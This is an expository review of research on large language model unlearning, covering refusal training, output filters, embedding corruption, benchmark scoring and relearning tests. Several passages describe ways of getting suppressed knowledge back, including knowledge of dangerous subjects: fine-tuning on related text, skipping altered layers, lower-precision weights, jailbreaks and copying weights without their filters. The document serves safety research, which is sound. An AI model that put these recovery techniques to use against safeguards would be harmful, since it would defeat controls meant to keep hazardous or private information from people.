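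On TOFU's invented authors, an instruction made no difference, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the answers instead. They used GPT-4 to check each answer for information about an author on the forget list. With 10% of the authors on the list, the system withheld 92.2% of the answers it should have withheld and answered 99.5% of the other questions correctly. Searching for the authors' names did just as well, at 92% and 100%. The original Llama 2 7B worked poorly as a filter because it blocked most of the harmless answers too.

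Output filters don't work on WMDP's multiple-choice questions because a one-letter answer contains nothing a filter can recognise. For this benchmark, the filter instead checked whether the question itself would suit a general college exam. If it wouldn't, the software prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer.

### Corrupting the question

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, also start with a filter, a small classifier that checks each question. They want the model to respond as if it had never trained on the forget set, and they point out that such a model would hardly ever give a stock refusal. Their method, ECO, therefore corrupts the flagged question instead of blocking it. After the model converts the tokens into embeddings, the software changes one number in each embedding. The model's unchanged layers then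 produce an answer from embeddings that no longer represent the question properly.

The developer tunes the amount of damage until the answers score about the same as a retrained model's would. She doesn't have a retrained model, so she estimates its score. For multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest aiming for the score that random guessing would get. That changes the objective from matching a retrained model to removing a capability.

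The table gives WMDP accuracy for Zephyr 7B, as each team reports it.

| Source and method | Where it acts | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaker: before | | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| Thaker: RMU | Weights | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |
| Thaker: instruction | Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Thaker: filter | Before the model | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |
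| Liu: before | | 64.2% | 43.1% | 48.3% | 58.9% |
| Liu: RMU | Weights | 29.7% | 28.1% | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Liu: ECO | Embeddings | 24.7% | 24.4% | 26.5% | 58.9% |

RMU's designers deliberately left chemistry alone, so its chemistry scores aren't failures. ECO's unchanged general knowledge score is not very surprising, because ECO doesn't alter the model's weights and the score can fall only if its classifier flags harmless questions. Leaving the weights unchanged is an advantage when a harmless subject is close to the forbidden one. When the researchers tried to remove law from Zephyr but keep jurisprudence, RMU cut the jurisprudence score from 74.1% to 37.0%, while ECO left it at 74.1%.

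ECO also did very well on TOFU, where its answers were barely distinguishable from a retrained model's on the standard statistical test. But the writers in TOFU are fictional, so the model could only have learned about them from the forget set. A model that can't read the name in a question therefore behaves much like one that never saw the name in training. The match would be worse for a real person, because a retrained model might still have learned about them from other sources.

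### The exposure argument

The argument for calling refusal and query blocking "unlearning" is that the harm comes from what people can get out of the system. Takashiro and colleagues describe a company whose model should give confidential information to employees and withhold it from the public. Deleting the information would be the wrong solution because the employees are entitled to it.

Thaker and colleagues make a similar argument about privacy. Once a company has published a model's weights, people have copies and nobody can recall the data. Unlearning for privacy therefore makes sense only when users reach the model through the company's servers, where they see nothing but outputs. Thaker and colleagues add that nobody has conclusively shown that fine-tuning prevents material from coming back better than a filter does.

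There is a practical attraction as well. Refusal training and filters need only some questions or a list of names, not the documents the model learned from, which the developer may be unable to find. (This doesn't hold for every method. In-context unlearning needs the records themselves, and Liu, Wang and colleagues bought a *Harry Potter* e-book to train the classifier that was meant to help a model forget it.)

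The objection to filtering is that the weights still hold the material, and the filter doesn't go with the weights if the company later publishes them or builds another product on them. Thaker and colleagues' argument covers weights that were public before the request, but not weights that leave the company afterwards. It also assumes that users ask straightforward questions and don't try to get around the filter.

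Refusal training has an advantage over blocking queries because the refusals are part of the model's weights. Shen and colleagues attacked LUNAR by skipping the altered layers, subtracting the redirection and storing the weights at lower precision. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones never rose above 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. These attacks didn't include further training, which anyone with the weights can try.

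Exposure seems a good reason to build a filter, and a filter may be enough for a model that never leaves the company's servers. Exposure is a weaker reason to call the filter unlearning, because the protection depends on where the model runs, and the novelist's lawyer couldn't tell that from the word "unlearning". Usage hasn't become stricter. *ICCU* (2026), which uses refusal rules in the prompt, compares itself with "filter-based unlearning" that leaves the base model unmodified.

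### What each method could do for the novelist

The table assumes that each method works as intended on the four requests about the novelist.

| Method | Remove the diary's effect | Remove all knowledge of her | Stop insults | Refuse questions about her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" training, LUNAR | No | No | Yes, if it covers provocations | Yes |
| In-context unlearning | In outputs only, for a few short records | No | No | No |
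| Filter | No | No | Yes, if it checks answers | Yes |
| ECO | In outputs only, on the measures used for tuning | No | Not tested | No, it answers badly instead |

None of them removes all knowledge of her, since none is designed to take anything out of the weights. For the diary, ECO could in principle bring the birthplace answer down to the reference's 40%, if someone told the company that this was the right figure. But ECO's damage makes the whole question harder for the model to read. It can't separate what the model learned from the diary from what it learned from the newspapers, so a setting that gives 40% for the birthplace could be wrong for everything else.

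### Erasure and refusal in one method

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) aim to combine the two approaches in *Distinguishable Deletion*. They argue that methods that suppress answers make the model produce gibberish or fabrications, while methods that only refuse leave the knowledge in the model for an attacker to extract. They classify in-context unlearning as refusal, although its prompts contain no instruction to refuse.

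Their method trains the weights and then adds a check on the answers. Both parts depend on a quantity called free energy, which they compute from the scores $z_v$ that the model gives to each possible next token $v$. In its simplest form it is

$$E=-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The energy is about −10 if three tokens score 10, 2 and 1, and about −2.4 if they score 2, 1 and 0. Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has an answer ready, and high energy as a sign that it is picking words more or less at random. Training raises the energy above one limit on the forget set and keeps it below another on the retain set. After training, the system averages the energy of the highest-energy tokens in each answer and replaces the answer with a refusal if the average exceeds a threshold.

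The check needs the energy gap that training creates, and it hides the nonsense that training leaves behind. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU when the model must forget 10% of the authors. Higher scores are better. A language model judged the quality of the replies to questions about the forgotten authors.

| Method | Erasure | Retention | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.16 | 7.88 | 6.25 |
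| NPO | 6.95 | 5.32 | 4.37 |
| RMU | 7.77 | 7.23 | 0.29 |
| DPO | 5.94 | 7.32 | 7.54 |
| Combined method | 9.48 | 7.78 | 8.65 |

The combined method improves on plain blocking by less than the paper's motivation suggests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recognised 100% of the forget questions before and after an adversarial attack. The attack reduced the recognition rate of in-context unlearning from 77.8% to 31.4%, but that of Thaker and colleagues' guardrail only from 96.8% to 95.6%.

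High energy doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge, either. Subtracting 8 from all three scores in the first example raises the energy from −10 to −2 but leaves every token's probability unchanged. A model could therefore learn to assign high energy to forbidden subjects and still retain the knowledge. The erasure score is better evidence that something in the weights changed, because it includes the probability the model gives to reworded versions of the correct answer, which a check on finished answers can't affect.

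The evaluation is good evidence that the complete system rarely gives the forgotten answers and instead declines politely. Yang and colleagues also report little deterioration under translated questions, jailbreaks and further training, which they attribute to energy scores stable enough to keep triggering refusals. This result depends on both the weights and the check, and someone who copies the weights can leave out the check. The main comparisons don't include a retrained model, although TOFU supplies one, so they can't show whether the forget set's influence has been removed. If that model behaved like Shen and colleagues' retrained model, it would often make up an answer where this system refuses.

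## Benchmarks that score different goals under one name, 2024–2026

A company that has changed its model to make it forget the novelist will want to measure how well the change worked. Most researchers use a benchmark with two sets of questions, one the model should no longer answer and one it should still answer. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, reviewed 72 papers from that year on a public reading list and found this design in 82% of them. Almost half used one of the same five benchmarks.

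Whether a low score on the first set is good news depends on what the developer was trying to do.

### Four systems and two rankings

Suppose four developers each try to make a model forget the novelist, and a tester asks each resulting model where she was born. The original model names the right town 90% of the time, and the retrained reference model does so 40% of the time.

| System | What it does | Names the right town | Rank if lower is better | Distance from 40% | Rank if closer is better |
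|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers as often as the retrained reference | 40% | 4th | 0 points | 1st |
| B | Refuses | 0% | Joint 1st | 40 points | Joint 3rd |
| C | Names a wrong town | 2% | 3rd | 38 points | 2nd |
| D | Filters the question (the weights still give 90%) | 0% | Joint 1st | 40 points | Joint 3rd |

The order reverses completely. This happens whenever every system scores at or below the reference, because a lower score is then farther from the reference.

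B and D tie in both rankings, although anyone who copied D's weights would get the right town 90% of the time. C keeps giving the same false town, while a model that had never read about the novelist would guess different towns on different runs, even though it might also score 2%.

### TOFU and its invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed the *TOFU* benchmark so that a retrained reference would take little compute to make. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Without guidance, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The retrained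 reference is the same starting model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which avoids repeating the pre-training.

No other text mentions these authors, so deleting the forget set's influence has the same effect as removing all knowledge of an author. A good result therefore can't show which of the two a method would achieve for a real person.

One of TOFU's measures is ROUGE-L recall, which compares the wording of the model's answer with the stored one:

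$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}=\frac{\text{words the two answers share, in the same order}}{\text{words in the stored answer}}$$

One stored answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that ended the sentence with "Romance" instead would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, despite getting the only fact wrong. Llama 2 scored 0.36 on the invented authors before training on them and 0.98 afterwards. A model that doesn't know the answers can still score well above zero, so a score near zero is more likely to come from refusals or gibberish.

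The truth ratio looks at probabilities instead of wording. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a$ in the same style. The ratio is

$$R=\frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over the wrong answers}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't look unlikely merely because they are long. If the paraphrase gets 0.5 and the wrong answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and the model evidently favors the truth. If both get 0.2, the ratio is 1. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on.

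No particular ratio counts as forgetting. The researchers calculate $R$ for every question about the forgotten authors, once with the changed model and once with the retrained reference, and compare the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F(x)$ be the share of a model's ratios that are no higher than $x$. With $n$ questions, the test takes the largest gap between the two models and converts it into a p-value, roughly

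$$D=\max_x\big|F_{\text{changed}}(x)-F_{\text{retrained}}(x)\big|,\qquad p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

The p-value, which TOFU calls forget quality, is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models had the same underlying distribution of ratios. Values above 0.05 conventionally count as a pass, because the test then finds no significant difference between the models. As a check, Maini and colleagues compared two reference models, trained on 90% and 95% of the authors, on authors absent from both training sets, and got a p-value of 0.87.

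Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 with two forgotten authors (40 questions) and about 0.0000002 with 20 authors (400 questions). The same gap passes with the smaller forget set and fails with the larger one, so forget quality is comparable only between forget sets of the same size.

A separate score, model utility, combines probability, ROUGE and truth ratio on three other sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. It is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one bad result can lower it sharply. Eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

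The researchers tested gradient ascent, two variants that also use the retain set, and training the model to answer "I don't know". With two authors to forget, none of the four methods reached a forget quality of 0.05, even after twice the usual amount of training. With ten authors, several methods scored well on forget quality but left the model unusable.

A ruined model can score high on forget quality because a model that writes random words gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities. Its truth ratios can therefore resemble those of a model that was never trained on the authors. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on model utility to expose it. A paper that reports forget quality without utility omits the score that would reveal gibberish.

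### MUSE and its six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. In its News collection, the forget and retain sets are different BBC articles, all more recent than the starting model. In its Books collection, the forget set is the *Harry Potter* novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them. Like the newspapers in the novelist's case, the wiki stays in the training data, and the reference model retrained without the novels still scores 28.9 out of 100 on questions about them, compared with 59.4 for the model trained on both the novels and the wiki.

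| Criterion | Measure | Retrained reference in the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorization | ROUGE when the model continues a forgotten passage | No |
| No knowledge memorization | ROUGE on questions about the forgotten text | No |
| No privacy leakage | Membership inference, relative to the reference | Yes |
| Utility preservation | ROUGE on questions about the retain set | No |
| Scalability | Change in the scores as the forget set grows | No |
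| Sustainability | Change in the scores over successive requests | No |

The privacy formula is

$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{changed}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

AUC measures how well a membership inference attack separates forgotten passages from similar ones the model never trained on. A value of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance. In MUSE, values near 0 mean the forgotten passages still look like training data, and values near 1 mean the model's loss on them is suspiciously high. The reference scored 0.47 on News, so a changed model at 0.94 would have a leak of +100%, and one at 0 would have a leak of −100%. Lee and colleagues accept a leak between −5% and +5%.

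The benchmark is based on the principle that a changed model should score about the same as the retrained model on any measure. Only the privacy formula applies this principle, since a lower score is always treated as better for both kinds of memorization. But the paper also lists the retrained model's scores, so readers can rank the methods either by lowest memorization or by closeness to the retrained model. The table gives results for News.

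| Method | Verbatim | Knowledge | Knowledge: distance from reference | PrivLeak | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.4 | 63.9 | 30.8 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 33.1 | 5.2% | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 33.1 | 24.4% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 2.1 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO + retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 21.5 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
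| *Who's Harry Potter?* (decoding version) | 19.7 | 21.2 | 11.9 | 109.6% | 28.3 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 33.1 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

Gradient ascent and NPO both have a knowledge score of zero, which is the best possible if lower is better, but is 33.1 points below the retrained reference. Task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights, removed nothing. It scored 66.2, slightly more than the untouched model and 33.1 points above the reference. All three methods therefore tie for last place when ranked by distance from the reference.

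A method that comes close to the reference on one score can be far from it on others. Gradient ascent with extra training on the retain set came closest on knowledge, but it scored far too low on verbatim text, and its ROUGE score on retained questions was only half the reference's. Its privacy leak was also large, because the model's loss on the forgotten articles was conspicuously high. Plain gradient ascent had the smallest leak, 5.2%, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything.

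The row labeled *Who's Harry Potter?* reports results for a different method from the one Eldan and Russinovich used. They fine-tuned their model, whereas Lee and colleagues leave the original weights unchanged and combine two models' probabilities as the answer is generated. By the definitions used here, Lee and colleagues' method is a form of query blocking, and its results aren't evidence about the fine-tuned model.

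### What RWKU and WMDP scores measure

RWKU, which covers famous people, and WMDP, which covers dangerous subjects, have no retrained reference model, so the natural comparison is with the model before unlearning. If the RWKU score for Stephen King falls from 80 to 40, the model reproduces less of the correct wording about him in reply to the benchmark's ordinary and adversarial prompts. Yoon and colleagues describe this as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge. It can't show whether 40 is above or below what a model never trained on the relevant documents would score, because nobody has specified which documents those are.

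WMDP measures performance on a type of exam, which suits the objective of capability removal. Lower scores indicate better removal only down to 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model that scored 5% would almost certainly still be able to identify the right answers and be selecting others.

The questions a model should still answer after unlearning raise a similar problem. Thaker, Hu and colleagues point out that if some of these questions depend on the removed material, effective unlearning should lower the score on them too. RWKU counts any such drop as damage, whereas comparison with a model retrained without that material would show how large a drop to expect.

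### TOFU without the retrained model

TOFU supplies a retrained model as the reference, but researchers don't have to use it. Yoon and colleagues name two 2025 papers, by Yuan and colleagues and by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, that use TOFU's questions without the retrained model and judge forgetting by whether the original answer disappears. By that measure, System B beats System A, although TOFU was designed to rank System A higher.

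Descriptions of TOFU have changed too. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" and describes the goal as reducing memorization of the forget set, preserving other knowledge and resisting extraction, without mentioning a reference model. *SOUL* (2024) describes the statistical test as a comparison between the forget and retain sets. This may just be loose wording, but such a test would measure something different. Maini and colleagues compared the truth ratios of the two sets within a single retrained model and got a p-value of about $10^{-19}$, so the ideal model would treat the two sets very differently.

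Other papers kept the original target. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) plots each method's progress toward the model trained only on the retain set. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) applies the same standard to ROUGE. When the task is to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, it rates its own method as better because that method's ROUGE score is closest to the retrained model's. It attributes the much lower scores of competing methods to nonsensical answers, though those methods would have ranked first if lower ROUGE counted as better.

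In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which reviews more than 180 papers, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue against using a retrained model as the reference, because retraining a large language model is generally infeasible and outside auditors can't get the training data anyway. They say instead that the model should no longer memorize the content to be forgotten and should preserve everything else. Their practical objection is fair for knowledge from pre-training, but it doesn't apply to TOFU, where retraining means fine-tuning on a few thousand short answers. The new wording also changes the goal, since "no longer memorize" suggests that the lowest score is best.

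### Small changes to the questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues tested the benchmarks by making harmless changes to the questions. Each question in TOFU concerns one author. The researchers put two questions in the same prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should remember. The retrained model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, naming Adwoa Ampomah. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused to answer either question. ECO, which corrupts questions flagged by a classifier, left the prompt unchanged and named both authors.

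Over many such pairs, both methods became much worse at answering the question they should have answered. Gradient ascent started from a lower level but hardly changed. It had looked like the weakest of the three on the ordinary TOFU questions, but part of the other two methods' advantage there came from sorting prompts into two kinds.

For WMDP, the researchers replaced one wrong option in harmless exam questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The original Zephyr model generally did slightly better than before, but the accuracy of the model altered with RMU fell by 28% across all subjects, to nearly the level of guessing. The name of a virus in one option seems to be enough to trigger the scrambled activations that RMU trains into a model.

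They also improved the search for authors' names from Thaker, Maurya and colleagues' guardrail study by checking questions as well as answers. On TOFU, this filter withheld 100% of the answers with two or ten authors to forget and 99.7% with twenty, where it missed one that used only a surname. It never blocked a question about anyone else. The filter therefore looks almost perfect on an output-failure score, but the score that needs the retrained reference can't be calculated, because the truth ratio is undefined when every version of an answer that contains the name has a probability of zero.

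When ECO is tested on WMDP, the testing software puts a line naming the topic before each question, and the harmless topics often include the word "college". According to Thaker, Hu and colleagues, ECO's classifier had learned to look for that word. Without the line, it sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than chance. They examined the first version of the ECO paper, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about the WMDP scores, close to random guessing, that ECO's developers reported.

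These benchmarks came with warnings against relying on them alone. The WMDP paper says that doing so "may yield a false sense of model safety". Thaker, Hu and colleagues still found several papers that used no other tests.

### Scoring the scores

A more systematic check is to apply each score to models already known to have learned, or not learned, the facts in question. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), a team that included three of TOFU's creators, did this in *OpenUnlearning* with Llama 3.2 1B and the 20-author version of TOFU. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, in formats such as biographies and reworded questions, and another 30 on similar text without those facts. They measured a score's faithfulness as the chance that it ranks a random model from the first group above a random model from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

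The truth ratio did best, at 0.95. Extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete unaided, scored 0.92. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to supply the rest has an extraction strength of 0.75. ROUGE scored 0.79, meaning the ignorant model came out ahead about one time in five. The probability of a paraphrased correct answer did worst, at 0.71.

But their truth ratio differs slightly from TOFU's. They divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.1 gets 0.2 under TOFU's formula and 0.83 under theirs. When a model forgets, TOFU's ratio rises and theirs falls, so readers have to check which version a table reports.

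Dorna and colleagues then compared eight methods, giving each 27 attempts to find good settings. The forgetting score combines four memorization scores, with higher values meaning less knowledge. The privacy score uses membership inference relative to the retrained reference. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility.

| Model or method | Forgetting | Distance from reference | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
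|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent + retain set | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| DPO toward refusals | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
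| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

Gradient ascent with the retain set ranks first of the eight methods on forgetting and last overall. SimNPO ranks sixth on forgetting but first overall, and its forgetting score almost equals the retrained reference's. The reference would rank seventh of nine if it were included with the methods and scored on forgetting alone. These measurements of real models show the same reversals as the novelist example.

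It is also unclear which goal the overall score measures. The privacy score rises as a method gets closer to the reference, but the forgetting score keeps rising after the method has passed it. A model with 0.60 for forgetting and perfect scores for privacy and utility, if one could exist, would get 0.82 overall, well above the retrained model's 0.58. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings, and they leave choosing the best way to later work.

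### How the reference answer can mislead

A retrained reference model helps only if the score compares enough of its behavior with the unlearned model's. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B to try to make it forget 1% of the authors in TOFU. Forget quality, which they report as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where zero is best. But when asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the authors it was meant to forget, the model still replied word for word that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

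The improvement came from TOFU's use of paraphrased answers. The changed model gave the paraphrases probabilities similar to the retrained model's, but still gave the original sentences very high ones. With the original sentences in the formula, forget quality fell to −31.05. (That figure is hard to explain if the test used only the 40 questions in this forget set, because its p-value could then never be lower than about $2\times10^{-23}$. The recited answer is better evidence.)

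A TOFU score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a reader who used the score as a pass-or-fail test would correctly conclude that the model hadn't forgotten. It would be a mistake to treat a higher p-value that is still below the threshold as partial forgetting.

Cho and colleagues propose a score called FADE that doesn't depend on a chosen answer. It takes 100 answers to each question from each model and measures how much less likely they are under the other model:

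$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{retrained}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{retrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{changed}}(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{changed}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{changed}}(x)}{p_{\text{retrained}}(x)}\right]$$

All the probabilities are conditional on the question. The score is zero if every answer has the same probability under both models, and it has no upper limit.

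If each answer to the birthplace question counts as either right or wrong, System A scores zero, the untouched model (90% correct) scores 1.30, and System C (2% correct) scores 1.32. C is therefore slightly further from the retrained reference than the untouched model is, although it is closer in percentage points (38 against 50). On actual text the difference would be larger, because C nearly always names the same wrong town, while the reference's wrong answers vary.

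Cho and colleagues found this when they tested five real methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and DPO. Many of the resulting models had better forget quality than the original but a worse FADE score, so unlearning had made them worse by the standard of retraining equivalence.

FADE requires a retrained model, so it can't help with pre-training data when nobody will retrain the model without that data. It also penalizes a stock refusal very heavily, because a retrained model would hardly ever produce that exact sentence. This penalty is correct when the aim is to match the retrained model but irrelevant to withholding an answer.

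### When zero is the right target

Output-failure scores are still valid. If the request is that the product give no answers about the novelist, Systems B and D should rank first, and a retrained reference would be the wrong standard.

Critics of current practice accept this. Yoon and colleagues say such measures are informative about what a model produces under particular prompts, and object only when researchers present them as evidence that the model is equivalent to a retrained one. Thaker, Hu and colleagues likewise accept filters for models that users reach only through a company's servers, if nobody requires the weights to match a retrained model's. They add that filters can work better than changing the weights.

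A developer who states that goal still needs a score that fits it. The paired questions from TOFU are a fair test of non-disclosure, because people often ask about two things at once and a useful product would answer the permitted half. The score should also check for the fact rather than the wording. Suppose the stored answer is "She was born in Dover" and System C says "She was born in Leeds". ROUGE gives that reply 0.8 out of 1, which suggests that C disclosed most of the answer, but C names the right town only 2% of the time.

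## Testing whether forgotten material is gone or hidden, 2024–2026

Benchmarks of this kind test a model without changing it, so they can't distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that still stores it but no longer outputs it. In 2024, several teams began retesting models after training them a little more or storing their weights at lower numerical precision.

### The logic of a recovery test

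A relearning test trains a model further to see whether it picks up supposedly forgotten material faster than a model that never had it. Suppose the novelist's original model correctly describes the quarrel in her diary 80% of the time, and unlearning reduces this to 2%. An auditor then fine-tunes the altered model on a few other pages of the diary that don't mention the quarrel, and the figure rises to 60%.

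The rise alone proves little, because the model may have inferred the quarrel from the pages, for example if they describe her crossing the street to avoid her brother. The auditor therefore trains the retrained reference on the same pages and asks it the same question. The table gives four possible results.

| Altered model after the test | Reference after the same test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
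| 60% | 3% | Some of the diary's influence remained |
| 60% | 60% | The pages could explain the whole rise, so the test is inconclusive |
| 2% | 3% | No sign of remaining influence, though a stronger test might find some |
| 2% | 60% | The altered model resists learning about the quarrel, so it still differs from the reference |

The last row matters because some developers train models to resist relearning. This resistance may help keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but a model that had never seen the diary wouldn't resist learning it.

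### Relearning from related text

Some early relearning tests included the answers in the extra training text. One team retrained a model on the first three *Harry Potter* books, which contain the answers to questions such as who Harry's friends are. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues tried to avoid this by using only text that didn't contain the answers.

Researchers trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU's invented authors and used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked for the titles of the other books. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for example, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Before this fine-tuning, the model was given the first title and asked for another, and it answered "Tensor Law" followed by gibberish. After 30 steps of relearning, it answered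 "Le Petit Sultan". After 48 steps, it had begun to copy the relearning text too closely and answered "Promise by the River Algiers".

As a control, Hu and colleagues gave the same relearning text to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never trained on TOFU. This copy recovered none of the missing titles, while the unlearned model recovered between 20% and 40%, depending on how long the relearning lasted. A stricter control would have trained on the other 190 authors first, but this probably makes little difference, because nobody could work out the title "Le Petit Sultan" from other authors' books. The result is good evidence that gradient ascent left some of the forget set's influence in the weights. Relearning recovered over 70% of the titles after light unlearning, and fewer after heavy unlearning.

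Their *Harry Potter* experiment is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the novels and related text, then applied Eldan and Russinovich's method. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the altered model answered "Emily". After they trained it again on excerpts from the books that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger". This is evidence against a claim that the method removed all knowledge of the books. It is much weaker evidence about whether the method removed the influence of the fine-tuning text, because Llama 2 had almost certainly learned Hermione's name in pre-training. A model that was never fine-tuned on that text would probably give the right answer too.

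A smaller experiment suggests how the missing words come back. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to recite lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark", then made it forget the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". When the pair had originally appeared seven times, 17 steps of this training brought "Mark" back in every test. With three appearances it came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. They propose that unlearning makes each word less likely but doesn't break the association between them, so restoring the first also restores the second.

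The relearning text doesn't have to be closely related to the forgotten material. In the same experiment, lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and gibberish restored it in 9%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similarity of subject has a limited effect and that the main cause of relearning is the rigid sentence structure of the forget set. It reports that breaking up this structure made unlearning faster and consistently suppressed relearning.

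Tests on dangerous subjects have also recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the text about it would have been different, and so would the weights of any model trained on that text. Removal is complete only if the weights after unlearning give no clue to which year is correct:

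$$I\big(U(\theta),Y\big)=0$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model's weights, $U$ is the unlearning method and $Y$ is the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The objective is to remove a fact regardless of its source. The reference model retrained without the diary would fail this test on the novelist's birthplace, because it learned the town from the newspapers.

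Nobody can calculate $I$ for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They choose facts that don't imply one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). If unlearning trained the model to suppress these facts in general, retraining on some of them should make it answer questions about the rest correctly again.

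They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Their main measure is

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the altered model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

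For facts that Llama had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the method reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce that accuracy to 25%, the model still recovered most of the dates.

Because a model can guess, the target recovery rate should be above zero. If the original model gets 90% of four-option questions right, a model that knows nothing and gets 25% by guessing has a recovery rate of 28%.

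The results were different for invented people with random birth years, which Llama first had to learn by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods were below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the retraining taught it very little. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, the other two methods came close to that control.

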